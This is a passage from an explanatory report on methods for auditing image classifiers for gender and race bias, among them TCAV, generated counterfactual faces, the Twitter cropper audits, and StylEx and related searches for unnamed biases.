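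Kim and colleagues applied the method to two widely used networks that sort photographs into everyday categories. Neither network had labels for race or gender. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and "ping-pong ball" was associated with a particular race, as earlier researchers had noticed from individual images. The race association was stronger in layers closer to the output. These results suggest the networks' outputs depend on something related to gender and race, but the researchers didn't measure whether the networks recognized aprons less often on men, so the results don't show a disparity.

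### Significance and the choice of examples

Any two sets of photographs produce a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. They halved the usual p-value cutoff to reduce false positives. The test ruled out some misleading results, such as a high score for "dotted" in photographs of zebras. But with 500 runs, even a score that stays close to 0.52 can differ significantly from 0.5, so an auditor should report the score along with its significance.

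Using more random photographs also makes the direction less variable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of the direction falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so doubling N cuts the variance about in half.

Adding more photographs can't fix a badly chosen concept. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network on artificial images in which triangles were the only red shapes. The concept "red" got a high score for the class "striped triangles", although the network made no mistakes on that class and probably wasn't using color. The direction for "red" partly represented "triangle" too. Similarly, a direction for "woman" may include long hair or make-up, and an auditor can't tell from a high score which of them matters to the classifier.

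Nicolson and colleagues also found that tests on neighboring layers can give opposite results for the same concept, and that changing the comparison photographs can change what a concept means. They recommend testing several layers and checking how closely the directions of related concepts align.

### Doctors and nurses again, with known amounts of bias

Tong and Kagal repeated the doctor-and-nurse experiment with both methods. They trained five networks on different mixes of men and women, with skin color balanced, and examined 200 heat maps from each. They counted a map as a sign of bias if it highlighted the face, head, hair or gender-specific headwear.

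| Men among training doctors, and women among nurses | Accuracy advantage for male doctors and female nurses | Heat maps suggesting bias | TCAV score on doctor photographs, "man" / "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +19.4 points | 38 of 200 | 100% / 54% |
| 75% | +3.7 | 40 of 200 | 96% / 57% |
| 50% | −4.0 | 32 of 200 | 89% / 82% |
| 25% | −9.2 | 36 of 200 | 58% / 91% |
| 0% | −25.9 | 38 of 200 | 62% / 94% |

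(The accuracy advantage is the average over the two occupations. The paper gives a gap of 2.0 for the balanced network, but its own accuracy figures imply 4.0.)

The heat maps barely distinguish the most biased networks from the balanced one, and chance could easily explain a difference between 38 and 32. One reason may be that the researchers retrained only the later layers, so all five networks shared the same feature maps.

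The concept scores show the direction of the bias but not its size. They are almost as lopsided for the 75 percent network as for the 100 percent one, although the 75 percent network's accuracy advantage is only a fifth as large. According to the paper, each gender served as the comparison set for the other, which should make the two directions opposites and the two scores add up to about 100 percent. For the balanced network, however, they add up to 171 percent, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

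The choice of examples caused problems here too. The photographs for the gender concepts showed mostly white people, so the gender scores partly measured race. In a related test on volleyball and basketball players, this imbalance raised the scores for volleyball.

### What later work has kept

Grad-CAM is still in use. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) uses it, along with a method that builds the explanation into the network, to check whether gender classifiers rely on irrelevant cues. Some researchers, including Serianni and colleagues, no longer rely on judging maps by eye. They turn the maps into scores, then retrain models to test for any bias the scores suggest.

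Later papers use concept directions for more than the original TCAV score. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, combines TCAV with LIME to estimate how much a decision about a single image depends on a concept. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) uses concept directions to look for bias in individual components of a newer type of network. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) finds directions without bias labels. On CelebA, its method picked out hair shape and length, but a single direction based on small patches could not capture gender because gender was too spread out across the image.

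## Testing image systems with generated faces that differ in one attribute

To find out whether long hair, make-up or face shape raised the label's score, researchers can change one of them and run the classifier again, as the journalists did with the entries in Rotterdam's file. A high concept score for "woman" doesn't show which of these features mattered. Researchers can't photograph the same person with lighter and then darker skin, so they use image generators to make counterfactual images, in which one attribute of a face changes and everything else should stay the same. The test needs only the system's outputs, so outsiders can run it on commercial products.

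### From random numbers to an estimated effect

The earlier studies mostly used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has two neural networks trained against each other. One turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the other learns to tell those pictures from real photographs. After training, the first network turns each list into a face, and similar lists produce similar faces.

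In 2020, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues described a careful version of the test in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They sampled faces from StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on photographs from Flickr, and paid people online to score each face for gender, skin color, age, hair length, facial hair, make-up and smiling. For each attribute, they fitted a dividing plane in the latent space and used the direction perpendicular to it to represent the attribute. Concept scores use a similar method on a classifier's internal activations.

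These directions usually overlap. Suppose a latent space has only two numbers, the direction for darker skin is (1, 0) and the direction for longer hair is (0.6, 0.8). A step of length 1 towards darker skin then also raises the hair score by 0.6. To prevent this, the auditor subtracts the part of the skin direction that it shares with hair:

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

Moving along the new direction leaves the hair score unchanged, because 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0. To get the same change in skin tone, the auditor has to move 1.25 times as far as along the original direction. If the overlap were 0.99 instead of 0.6, that factor would be about seven, and the generator might produce distorted faces.

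Balakrishnan and colleagues then took a random face, moved it to where the planes for skin color, hair length and gender cross, and stepped to either side of each plane. This produced eight versions of the face, one for each combination of two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders. They made 1,000 such sets, or 8,000 pictures.

Human annotators then scored all the new pictures, because a generator doesn't always produce what the auditor asked for. For example, annotators saw a man in one face that the researchers had intended as a woman. The researchers treated the annotators' labels as correct and discarded pictures that looked unrealistic or ambiguous.

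Finally, the auditor runs the system on the pictures and compares its errors. Suppose darkening the skin in 1,000 faces turns 30 correct answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into correct ones. The error rate rises by 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.8 to 3.2 points. If other attributes changed too, the auditor can adjust for them with a regression:

error = β₀ + β₁ × (dark skin) + β₂ × (long hair) + β₃ × (beard) + …

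Here β₁ estimates the effect of dark skin with the other listed attributes held fixed. Balakrishnan and colleagues used a logistic version, in which a coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of an error. The estimate is reliable only if the formula fits the data and includes every relevant attribute. The formula should also leave out any attribute that the one under study affects. For example, adjusting for how old people look would hide part of the effect of gray hair.

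### A smile classifier that responds to lipstick

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, had tried a simpler version without human raters. They trained a smile classifier and a GAN on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They used CelebA's labels to find a direction for each attribute, comparing 800 lists of numbers from portraits with the attribute and 800 from portraits without it. Smiling is correlated with several other labels in CelebA, so they balanced the number of smiling people in the two groups. Otherwise the direction for lipstick might also have added a smile.

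They then moved random faces one step along each direction and counted how often the classifier's answer changed:

| Edit | "Not smiling" became "smiling" | "Smiling" became "not smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| Heavy make-up | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| No beard | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Younger | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Stubble | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 0.9% | 12.4% |

The classifier's errors on real portraits followed the same pattern. It detected a smile on 17.5 percent of unsmiling people who wore lipstick, compared with 12.1 percent of those who didn't. It missed 13.0 percent of the smiles on people with goatees, compared with 6.7 percent on people without them.

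It is less clear which feature the classifier responds to, because adding make-up sometimes also removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. In the examples the researchers looked at, the expression stayed the same along many directions, but the direction for high cheekbones clearly changed the mouth, so they set that result aside. They could have missed smaller changes to the mouth, which is a good reason to use raters.

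### Skin tone or hair length?

Balakrishnan and colleagues used their method to revisit *Gender Shades*, an audit that found gender classifiers made the most errors on darker-skinned women. They trained two gender classifiers of their own because companies can change commercial ones without notice. On the audit's original photographs of members of parliament, both classifiers also did significantly worse on darker-skinned women than on other groups.

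After excluding children and teenagers, the researchers had 5,335 generated images. Among faces of the same gender and hair length, changing the skin tone had no consistent effect on errors, while shorter hair led to more errors on women. In the regression, facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all had significant effects, but the effect of skin color was negligible. For these two classifiers, almost none of the gap linked to skin tone remained once hair length and the other attributes were fixed.

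The photographs of parliamentarians could not have shown this, because they include almost no lighter-skinned women with short hair. The original audit suggests fixing the classifiers by adding darker-skinned women to the training data, whereas this result suggests adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

The classifiers may still be unfair. If darker-skinned women have short hair more often than lighter-skinned women, a classifier that makes more errors on short-haired women will misclassify darker-skinned women more often, and hair length becomes a proxy for skin tone. The result also doesn't apply to the Microsoft, IBM and Face++ products, which the researchers didn't test on generated faces.

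The test may also have missed a real effect of skin tone. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, it tended to add earrings. A classifier could use the earrings to recognize these women as female, which would hide any difficulty it had with dark skin. Lengthening a man's hair also often gave him a beard, probably because long-haired men in the training photographs tended to have one. This may be why longer hair didn't cause more errors on men. Annotators had scored beards, so the regression could adjust for them, but nobody had scored earrings.

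StyleGAN2 also produced mostly white faces when the researchers sampled from it at random. Human labels can help an auditor steer the generator toward other faces, but they can't supply kinds of face that it rarely or never makes. A darkened version of a white face may keep other features that are more common among white people, so a classifier's errors on it may be a poor guide to the classifier's errors on Black people.

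### Extending the test to face recognition

Face recognition is harder to test this way because there is no record of whether two generated faces belong to the same person. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), used human judgment instead. They chose 100 starting faces and made six versions of each, with one man and one woman who looked white, two who looked Black and two who looked East Asian in the same way. They varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of all 600 faces to produce 10,200 pictures and 48,000 pairs.

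Nine people judged each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the other five. They collected 555,000 judgments, including scores for individual pictures.

All three research models tested made the fewest errors on white faces. When age varied, they all did worst on Black men. One model did much worse on Black women when the pose varied. Differences between men and women were less consistent.

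The same pattern could come from the images rather than the system being tested if the generator drew Black faces less distinctly. The human judgments are some evidence against this, because annotators judged same-person pairs about equally similar across groups, and did the same for different-person pairs. But the researchers couldn't ensure that annotators came from different parts of the world, and people tend to be better at recognizing faces from their own group. Two versions of one invented person also often had nearly identical hair, which might have made matching too easy, but the researchers found similar trends after removing the hair.

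### Commercial image-labeling services

Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, edited real photographs instead of generating new faces. They argued that attributes are too entangled in an ordinary GAN, so they used a network trained from the start to keep gender or race separate from other attributes. One part of the network compresses the photograph into numbers, and training penalizes it if the person's gender can be predicted from those numbers. Another part rebuilds the picture from the numbers and a separate gender setting, which the auditor can raise or lower.

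One study used 64,500 photographs found by searching for 129 job titles. Each face had seven versions ranging from very masculine to very feminine, or five ranging from Black to white. Only the facial skin differed between versions, so a nurse kept the same hair, uniform and background. This makes the test conservative, since a service might respond more strongly to hair or clothes.

They sent the pictures to labeling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. For each label, they divided its frequency at each gender setting by its frequency at the neutral setting, then fitted a straight line to the ratios. A negative slope means the label appeared more often on more feminine faces. Clarifai's slope for "secretary" was −0.273, so within the range of settings seen in training, the most feminine faces got the label about 1.27 times as often as neutral ones, and the most masculine about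 0.73 times as often. "Nurse" also had a negative slope at Google (−0.073) and Amazon (−0.031), while IBM's "scientist" (0.254) and Clarifai's "surgeon" (0.087) had positive slopes.

The services generally responded less to race than to gender. The published tables list 68 labels with clear gender slopes and 36 with clear race slopes. Clarifai assigned "beautiful" and "physician" more often to lighter faces, as Google did with "beauty". But some of the steepest slopes are for race. IBM assigned "President of the U.S." (−0.367) and "first lady" (−0.323) more often to darker faces, perhaps because the training data contained many photographs of the Obamas. These results are strong evidence that the labels depended on the face, although they describe the services as they were around 2020.

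Ramesh, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Counterfactual Faces*, tested the image-understanding model in Instagram's Android app. They gave faces from eight groups the same accessory, hairstyle or beard, without editing race or gender, and compared how much the model's scores changed for each group.

The researchers generated 4,800 faces with a diffusion model, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise, and edited each in 19 ways. Automatic filters, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, rejected edits that distorted the face, failed to add the attribute or changed something else. Only 15,542 of the 91,200 edited pictures passed, about one in six. People checked a sample of 751 of these and found that 75 percent met the researchers' criteria, so some human checking is still necessary even after strict filtering.

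Adding sunglasses raised the model's "sunglass" score by 0.68 for East Asian men but 0.39 for Black women, a difference well outside the margins of error. A thick beard raised the "beard" score by 0.56 for East Asian men and only 0.13 for Indian men. The Indian men's original pictures may have included more stubble, which would leave less room for an increase. The researchers said they excluded combinations in which fewer than half the sampled edits passed the human check, yet their results include thick beards on East Asian women, for which none of the five sampled edits passed. The study does not show whether the disparities in scores affect anything that Instagram's users see.

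### Twitter's image cropper

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic previews seemed to favor white faces. One widely shared test put portraits of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a very tall picture, and the preview showed McConnell. Other users complained that previews of women sometimes showed their bodies instead of their heads.

The cropper predicted saliency, or how likely people are to look at each part of a picture. It used a model that Twitter had trained on records of eye movements. The model scored a grid of points, and the software cropped the picture around the one with the highest score.

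In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, the company's researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) tested the complaint on photographs of celebrities. They divided Black and white men and women into four groups. For each of the six pairs of groups, they joined a random photograph from each group side by side 10,000 times and recorded where the highest-scoring point fell. It fell on the white woman in 63.5 percent of her pairings with a Black man.

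Sims (2021), in *Twitter's image crop algorithm prefers younger, lighter, more feminine faces, study finds*, gives the other main results as preferences of 8 percent for women, 4 percent for white people, 7 percent for white women and 2 percent for white men. These are almost certainly percentage points above an even split, which is how Yee and colleagues presented their results. If so, the algorithm chose white men over Black men in about 52 percent of pairings, and white women over Black women in about 57 percent.

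The result for race depended on how the researchers combined the photographs. When they scored each one separately and compared the highest scores, the preference among men reversed in favor of Black men, and the preference for white women shrank. The preference for women over men remained. Yee and colleagues offered a speculative explanation that the model responds to contrast, since lighter skin stands out against the dark backgrounds in most portraits. This is consistent with a Twitter user's informal test of 92 pairs, in which Black faces did better on a plain white background.

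They also blamed the rule of always cropping around the highest-scoring point, an effect they called argmax bias. If one face scores 0.81 and another 0.80, the crop centers on the first face every time someone shares the picture, so a tiny difference in scores determines who appears.

To test the complaint about women's bodies, Yee and colleagues examined 100 tall photographs of each gender. At most three crops per gender missed the head, usually because of a jersey number or badge. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an independent audit by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, found a much higher rate in the kind of picture that users had complained about. It used 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events, with company logos in the background, and Twitter's software cropped 138 of them (41 percent) to focus on the body. The high-scoring points often lay on logos or accessories,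 so both studies suggest a similar cause, but the crops affect the women pictured in the same way regardless.

Prabhu and colleagues also made 3,000 tall pictures in the format of the Obama–McConnell test, with a white gap between two standardized portraits. They ran Twitter's cropper and similar tools from Google and Apple on 500 pictures for each pair of groups:

| Pair | Twitter | Google | Apple |
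|---|---|---|---|
| Black man / white man | 206 / 294 | 265 / 128 | 363 / 137 |
| Black woman / white woman | 91 / 409 | 209 / 180 | 396 / 104 |
| Black man / white woman | 52 / 448 | 299 / 99 | 389 / 111 |
| Black woman / white man | 256 / 244 | 196 / 193 | 385 / 115 |
| White man / white woman | 149 / 351 | 287 / 119 | 317 / 183 |
| Black man / Black woman | 231 / 269 | 294 / 120 | 161 / 339 |

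(Google's figures don't add up to 500 because its other crops showed the gap in the middle.)

Twitter's cropper chose white women over Black women 82 percent of the time, a much larger difference than in the company's study. Contrast with the background can't be the whole explanation, since a white gap should have helped the Black faces. Apple's tool strongly favored Black women. Prabhu and colleagues warned against relying on the exact figures, because changing the picture's proportions, lighting or background could change them greatly. An auditor of a system this sensitive should report results for several formats. Otherwise, a company could choose the format that made its product look best.

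Twitter and the independent auditors had both found disparities, but they used photographs of different people and so couldn't isolate the effect of skin tone. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, isolated it with generated faces in a contest Twitter held in the summer of 2021. The contest offered prizes to outsiders who found harms in the cropper, and Kulynych won the top prize of $3,500. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, his tool altered faces to make the software less likely to crop them out.

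Sims reports that the cropper favored lighter skin in 37 percent of cases, stereotypically feminine features in about 25 percent, and younger or slimmer faces in 18 percent. These are probably the shares of faces whose saliency score rose when they were changed in that direction. They can't be shares of direct comparisons between two versions of a face, because 37 percent would then mean that the cropper usually favored the darker version. In Ukrinform's *Ukrainian wins $3,500 for finding algorithmic bias in Twitter’s photo-cropping system*, Kulynych also lists warm skin color and smooth skin among the features that raised saliency.

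Kulynych acknowledged that the faces had different backgrounds, which might have affected the scores, and that the search might have missed stronger preferences. One person had also decided what counted as feminine or young. But another entry supported the age result by showing that the software rarely focused on people with white hair in group pictures. Other prizewinners found a preference for English over Arabic script in memes and for emojis with lighter skin.

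Twitter concluded that the biases seemed to lie in the saliency model itself and often came from the eye-tracking data. That is plausible, but nobody retrained the model during the contest to test it. Twitter had already begun to remove the cropper by then. In May 2021 it started showing photographs of standard proportions uncropped in the main timeline on phones, because it thought the decision to crop "is best made by people". Yee and colleagues had recommended dropping saliency-based cropping even though the racial gaps they measured were fairly small, partly because equal rates for each group wouldn't give people control over how they appeared.

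### Whether an edit can change someone's race

Some scholars reject the idea behind these tests. Denton and colleagues cite Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Emanuel Moss, who argue that a researcher can't change a person's race while keeping the rest of the person the same. On this view, being Black is a social position tied to a person's history and how other people treat them, and editing an image can change only the visible signs of that position.

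Denton and colleagues accepted much of this and edited specific features, such as beards and make-up. They used CelebA's "male" label to balance their examples but refused to edit faces along a "male" direction, because the edits would have applied a set of Hollywood conventions about how men and women look.

The objection is a good reason to describe results narrowly. An experiment can support the claim that the label changes when the skin is darker, but the claim that the label would change if this person were Black is much harder to defend. However, a narrow test can miss discrimination. If a system treats Black women badly because of their hairstyles, a test that changes skin tone but not hair won't detect it.

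### Passing the test with a disparity left over

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, showed that training a classifier to pass a counterfactual test can make a group disparity worse. They tested classifiers that label people in CelebA as blond or not, using an image editor to make men's faces look female and women's faces look male without changing hair color or length. Five people checked each edited pair, and 230 of 720 passed.

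They trained one classifier in the ordinary way and another to produce similar internal numbers for both versions of a face. They then measured how often each classifier's answer changed after an edit and how far its results differed between real men and women with the same true hair color. They also edited hair length separately:

| Training method | Accuracy | Answers changed by editing sex | Largest gap between men and women | Answers changed by editing hair length |
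|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 15.3% |
| Same result for both versions | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 20.4% |
| Adjusted to rely less on hair length | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 10.9% |

The classifier trained for consistency relied less on the face and more on hair length, which the editor had not changed. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90 percent of blond people with long hair and 40 percent of those with short hair, regardless of their faces. Changing the face never changes its answer, so it passes the test perfectly. But if 80 percent of blond women and 10 percent of blond men have long hair, it recognizes 80 percent of the women (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40) and 45 percent of the men (0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 40).

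Jung and colleagues proved that when a classifier passes the counterfactual test, its sensitivity to the correlated attribute limits the gap between groups. In this example, the gap can't exceed 90 − 40 = 50 points, and it would reach 50 only if all blond women had long hair and all blond men had short hair.

Their solution uses the ordinary classifier as a teacher. For each pair of faces, they averaged the teacher's internal numbers for the two versions and trained a new classifier to match that average for both. The ordinary classifier relied less on hair length than the one trained for consistency, and some of this carried over to the new classifier. The gap fell to 13.2 points, and accuracy dropped by about 2.5 points.

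Earlier work on tables of personal records found that passing a counterfactual test can guarantee equal treatment of groups under certain conditions. Those conditions are less likely to hold for photographs. "Sex" in a table is a recorded fact about a person that can influence many other entries, whereas in these edited pictures it means a set of facial features, such as a jawline or facial hair, that are correlated with hair length but don't cause it.

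A classifier can also have smaller gaps between groups and still fail the counterfactual test. In a smile-recognition task on a second set of photographs, a training method designed to reduce these gaps cut the largest one from 7.7 to 2.2 points. But editing a person's apparent sex still changed 16 percent of the classifier's answers, compared with 18 percent under ordinary training.

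## Searching for biases that nobody has named in advance

Tests that change a chosen attribute can find only the biases an auditor already suspects. Because Jung and colleagues thought of editing hair length, they found that their classifier relied on it. In the experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, nobody had thought to score earrings.

Some researchers therefore start with software that searches a generator's latent space for any change that moves the classifier's output. People then look at the pictures and name what changed. The two searches described here need access to the model itself, because they trace the output back through the classifier.

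### StylEx

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, which trains a new generator for each classifier. An ordinary generator may never learn to draw the details a classifier relies on, because its training doesn't involve that classifier. For example, one trained on retina photographs produced only healthy-looking retinas, so its images couldn't be used to explain how a classifier detects disease.

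An encoder network compresses a photograph x into a list of numbers. The software adds the classifier's output for x to the list, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from it as x′. Training minimizes the sum of four penalties:

loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

L_adv is high when x′ looks fake, and L_reg discourages erratic responses to small changes in the numbers. L_rec measures how much x′ differs from x, and L_cls measures how much the classifier's output for x′ differs from its output for x. If the classifier gives a photograph a 90 percent chance of showing a woman, L_cls is 0.31 when the rebuilt copy gets 60 percent and 0.002 when it gets 88 percent. Minimizing L_cls forces the generator to reproduce whatever the classifier responds to.

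The generator draws each picture from thousands of internal settings, called style coordinates, many of which control a single visible feature. To explain the label "woman", the software takes faces that the classifier doesn't label that way. It raises and lowers each coordinate, rebuilds the faces and records how far the score for "woman" rises. It picks the coordinate with the largest average rise, sets aside the faces whose scores rose by more than a threshold, and repeats the search on the rest. In this invented example, the threshold is 1:

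| | Coordinate A | Coordinate B | Coordinate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise for face 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Rise for face 2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Rise for face 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

StylEx picks coordinate A first and sets aside faces 1 and 2. It then picks C, although B has a higher average, because B has almost no effect for face 3. This helps the search find features that matter only for some people. Finally, StylEx shows viewers faces before and after a change to each chosen coordinate, and they name the difference.

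The researchers tried this on a classifier of perceived gender. Changing up to ten coordinates reversed the classifier's answer for 83.2 percent of 1,000 faces, while an older method of choosing coordinates reversed it for 14.3 percent. Most of the improvement came from the search, since a generator trained without the classifier still reached 82.7 percent. Training the generator with the classifier mattered far more for retinal images, where it raised the share from zero to 100 percent.

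The researchers tested whether people could recognize the attributes by showing them two animations of one coordinate changing and asking which of two other animations showed the same coordinate. For perceived gender, viewers were right 96 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the older method and 50 percent for guessing. Other viewers described each change in one to four words. For all but one of the coordinates from the face classifiers and the cat and dog classifier, all the viewers' descriptions shared a word.

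These results show that StylEx finds visible features that control the output, but it doesn't identify which of them are biases. A gender classifier can hardly avoid responding to a moustache, for example, so the auditor has to decide which features the classifier shouldn't use.

### Li and Xu's search

Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, tried to exclude the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect. Their software starts with an existing generator and a random direction in its latent space. It makes a row of pictures by taking equal steps along the direction, runs the classifier on them, and adjusts the direction to minimize

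L = −log(average change in output between neighboring pictures) + λ × (overlap with the target + overlap with known attributes)

The first term falls as the output changes more. If a gender classifier's probability of "male" is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 along the row, the average change is 0.12 and the term is 2.1. If the probability changes by only 0.01 per step, the term is 4.6.

On its own, this term could lead to the direction from female to male, which reveals no bias in a gender classifier. The second term penalizes overlap with that direction. The overlap is zero when the two directions are at right angles, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An auditor who already knows that age affects the output can add age to the known attributes to steer the search toward something else.

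The penalty could also hide a bias. If long hair and female faces are correlated in the generator's latent space, a search that avoids gender also partly avoids hair length. Li and Xu argue that this is manageable because the penalty discourages overlap without forbidding it.

They tested the search on planted biases in 480 combinations of target, bias and generator, using simple pictures of toys and shapes. They trained each classifier on skewed data where, for example, 90 percent of the hearts were large and 90 percent of the squares were small. They then measured how much the direction they found overlapped with the planted one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

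The average overlap was 0.23 for the toys and 0.17 for the shapes. The latent spaces had ten dimensions, where a random direction has an average overlap of about 0.26 with any given direction, so these figures don't support Li and Xu's conclusion that their method accurately discovers the bias. Increasing the skew in the toy pictures from 75 to 99 percent raised the overlap only from 0.23 to 0.25. The directions found did overlap less with the target than a random direction would, at 0.10 and 0.13. The measure may also be too harsh, because some latent dimensions can have no effect on the generated image, so two quite different directions can produce the same visible change.

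Li and Xu also used two face generators to search for biases in two gender classifiers trained on ordinary portraits. Nobody knew the true biases, so they treated the attribute that changed the output most, out of age, smiling, glasses and pose, as the right answer. The overlap was between 0.05 and 0.07 for three of the four combinations of classifier and generator, and 0.28 for the other. Chance would give about 0.04 in these larger latent spaces, so only the 0.28 result is clearly better than chance.

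When set to avoid all four attributes, the search produced changes that ten viewers could often name. In one combination, 68 percent of the answers were baldness or hair length, which fits Balakrishnan and colleagues' finding that hair length affects gender classifiers. In another, the most common answer was age, which the search was supposed to avoid, and skin tone came second with 36 percent. Some directions also mixed attributes, such as one that changed both lighting and beards.

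### What a panel of experts saw in medical images

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues applied StylEx to eight classifiers of eye photographs, retina photographs and chest X-rays. The panels that interpreted the results included doctors, machine learning engineers, epidemiologists and a specialist in how people use technology.

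The generators had 5,952 style coordinates. The software skipped 2,048 that tended to make crude changes to the whole picture, then changed each of the others by four standard deviations in 1,000 images. It kept those that moved the classifier's probability by more than 0.15 in a large enough share of images, usually around a tenth of each class. Some of the attributes it found were textbook signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart. Others probably reflected who was in the data and how staff had taken the pictures:

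| Change in the picture | Prediction that became more likely | The panel's suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thicker, denser eyeliner | Low hemoglobin | Women wear more eyeliner, and low hemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age |
| Darker X-ray | Abnormal chest | Sicker patients have bedside X-rays, which vary more in exposure |
| More visible bones | Black patient | Bone density may differ, possibly because of nutrition or environment |
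| Lower collarbones | Black patient | The mix of bedside and standard X-rays differs by race |

The eyeliner result has the most support. The same classifier predicted sex, and thicker eyeliner made "female" more likely. If the classifier uses make-up as a proxy for sex, it could miss low hemoglobin in women who don't wear any. The panel also asked whether the effect would hold for darker skin or other colors of eyeliner.

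The collarbone result was the opposite of what the panel expected. Collarbones tend to appear higher in bedside X-rays, and Black patients in the United States are hospitalized more often, so high collarbones should have pointed to a Black patient. But in this dataset, front-to-back X-rays, the type used at the bedside, made up 68.9 percent of Black patients' images and 75.9 percent of white patients'. That difference could explain the result, though the researchers say it needs more investigation.

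The panel also helped explain why a pale ring around the cornea made the classifier less likely to predict high blood sugar. The ring is more common in older people, and blood sugar tends to rise with age, so the opposite would be expected. The likely explanation depends on how patients were selected, which the altered images do not show. The photographs came from a diabetes screening program that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were probably healthier than usual.

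The researchers stress that their method doesn't establish causes. The edited pictures show that a classifier responds to something in the edit, but not why eyeliner and low hemoglobin occur together in the data.

### Naming biases in words

Other methods have software suggest the name. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, start with real photographs that the classifier gets wrong. In their method, Bias-to-Text, a captioning model describes the misclassified photographs in a class, and a program extracts the words that keep appearing. They then use CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, to score each word:

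score = average match with misclassified photographs − average match with correctly classified photographs

For a blond-hair classifier trained on CelebA, "man" scored 1.06, "face" −0.28 and "actress" −1.63. The captions mention faces whether or not the classifier is right, so "face" isn't a useful clue. The high score for "man" suggests that the classifier often misses blond men.

The researchers used such keywords to sort the training photographs into groups, then retrained the classifier to do better on the group with the most errors. After retraining, "man" no longer appeared among the keywords. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 47.7 to 90.4 percent, while average accuracy fell from 94.9 to 93.2 percent.

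A keyword is easier to act on than an animation, but it shows only a disparity, not what the classifier depends on. For example, the classifier could be missing blond men because of their short hair. The method also needs correct labels, and it can find only what the captions mention. Kim, Mo and colleagues warn that captioning models may do badly on medical images, so the method would probably have missed the collarbones. Captioning models can also be biased. Burns and colleagues showed that one often described women as men.

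Newer methods combine image generators with language models. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a system that needs no photographs. It adjusts the text prompt of a diffusion model until the classifier strongly assigns a chosen label to the generated pictures. A vision-language model captions 50 of these pictures, and a language model turns the captions into a report on possible biases. *DEXTER* includes reports on a classifier trained on the face dataset FairFaces. The risk is that the report may attribute the diffusion model's own biases to the classifier. For example, the diffusion model may usually draw nurses as women, whatever the classifier has learned.

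*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a system that is probably the stronger successor, because it tests its own suggestions. A multimodal language model proposes an attribute that a classifier might rely on, tests the proposal with images, and revises it if the results don't fit. The researchers built models that relied on known attributes, and the system consistently described those attributes better than versions that didn't revise their answers.

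### From a plausible name to a finding

Having people name the changes is the weakest step in these searches. The matching test for StylEx shows that viewers can recognize a change when they see it again, which is easier than saying what it is. Even when viewers agree on a word, it may describe only the most obvious part of the change. If an edit adds glasses and also deepens the lines around the eyes, all the viewers might say "glasses" while the classifier responds to the lines. StylEx also uses the classifier to train its generator, so its edits could include changes too faint for people to see.

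Many attributes are never named. In the medical study, 42 attributes passed the automatic filter, but the panels discussed only 15 of them, including three of the nine for race. One expert in each field had chosen those 15 in advance, partly for how clear and physiologically plausible they looked. This saves time, but it could remove the strange or subtle signals that the search is meant to find. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues also report that experts couldn't describe some of the changes they saw. An auditor should publish the number of unnamed attributes and how strongly each one affects the output.

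The name given to a bias is a hypothesis, and the auditor should test it on real images that weren't used in the search. Bias-to-Text doesn't do this by default, since it scores keywords on the same photographs that produced them. The auditor should also account for the number of tests, because even if none of the 42 medical attributes had a real effect, about two would appear significant at the usual 5 percent level.

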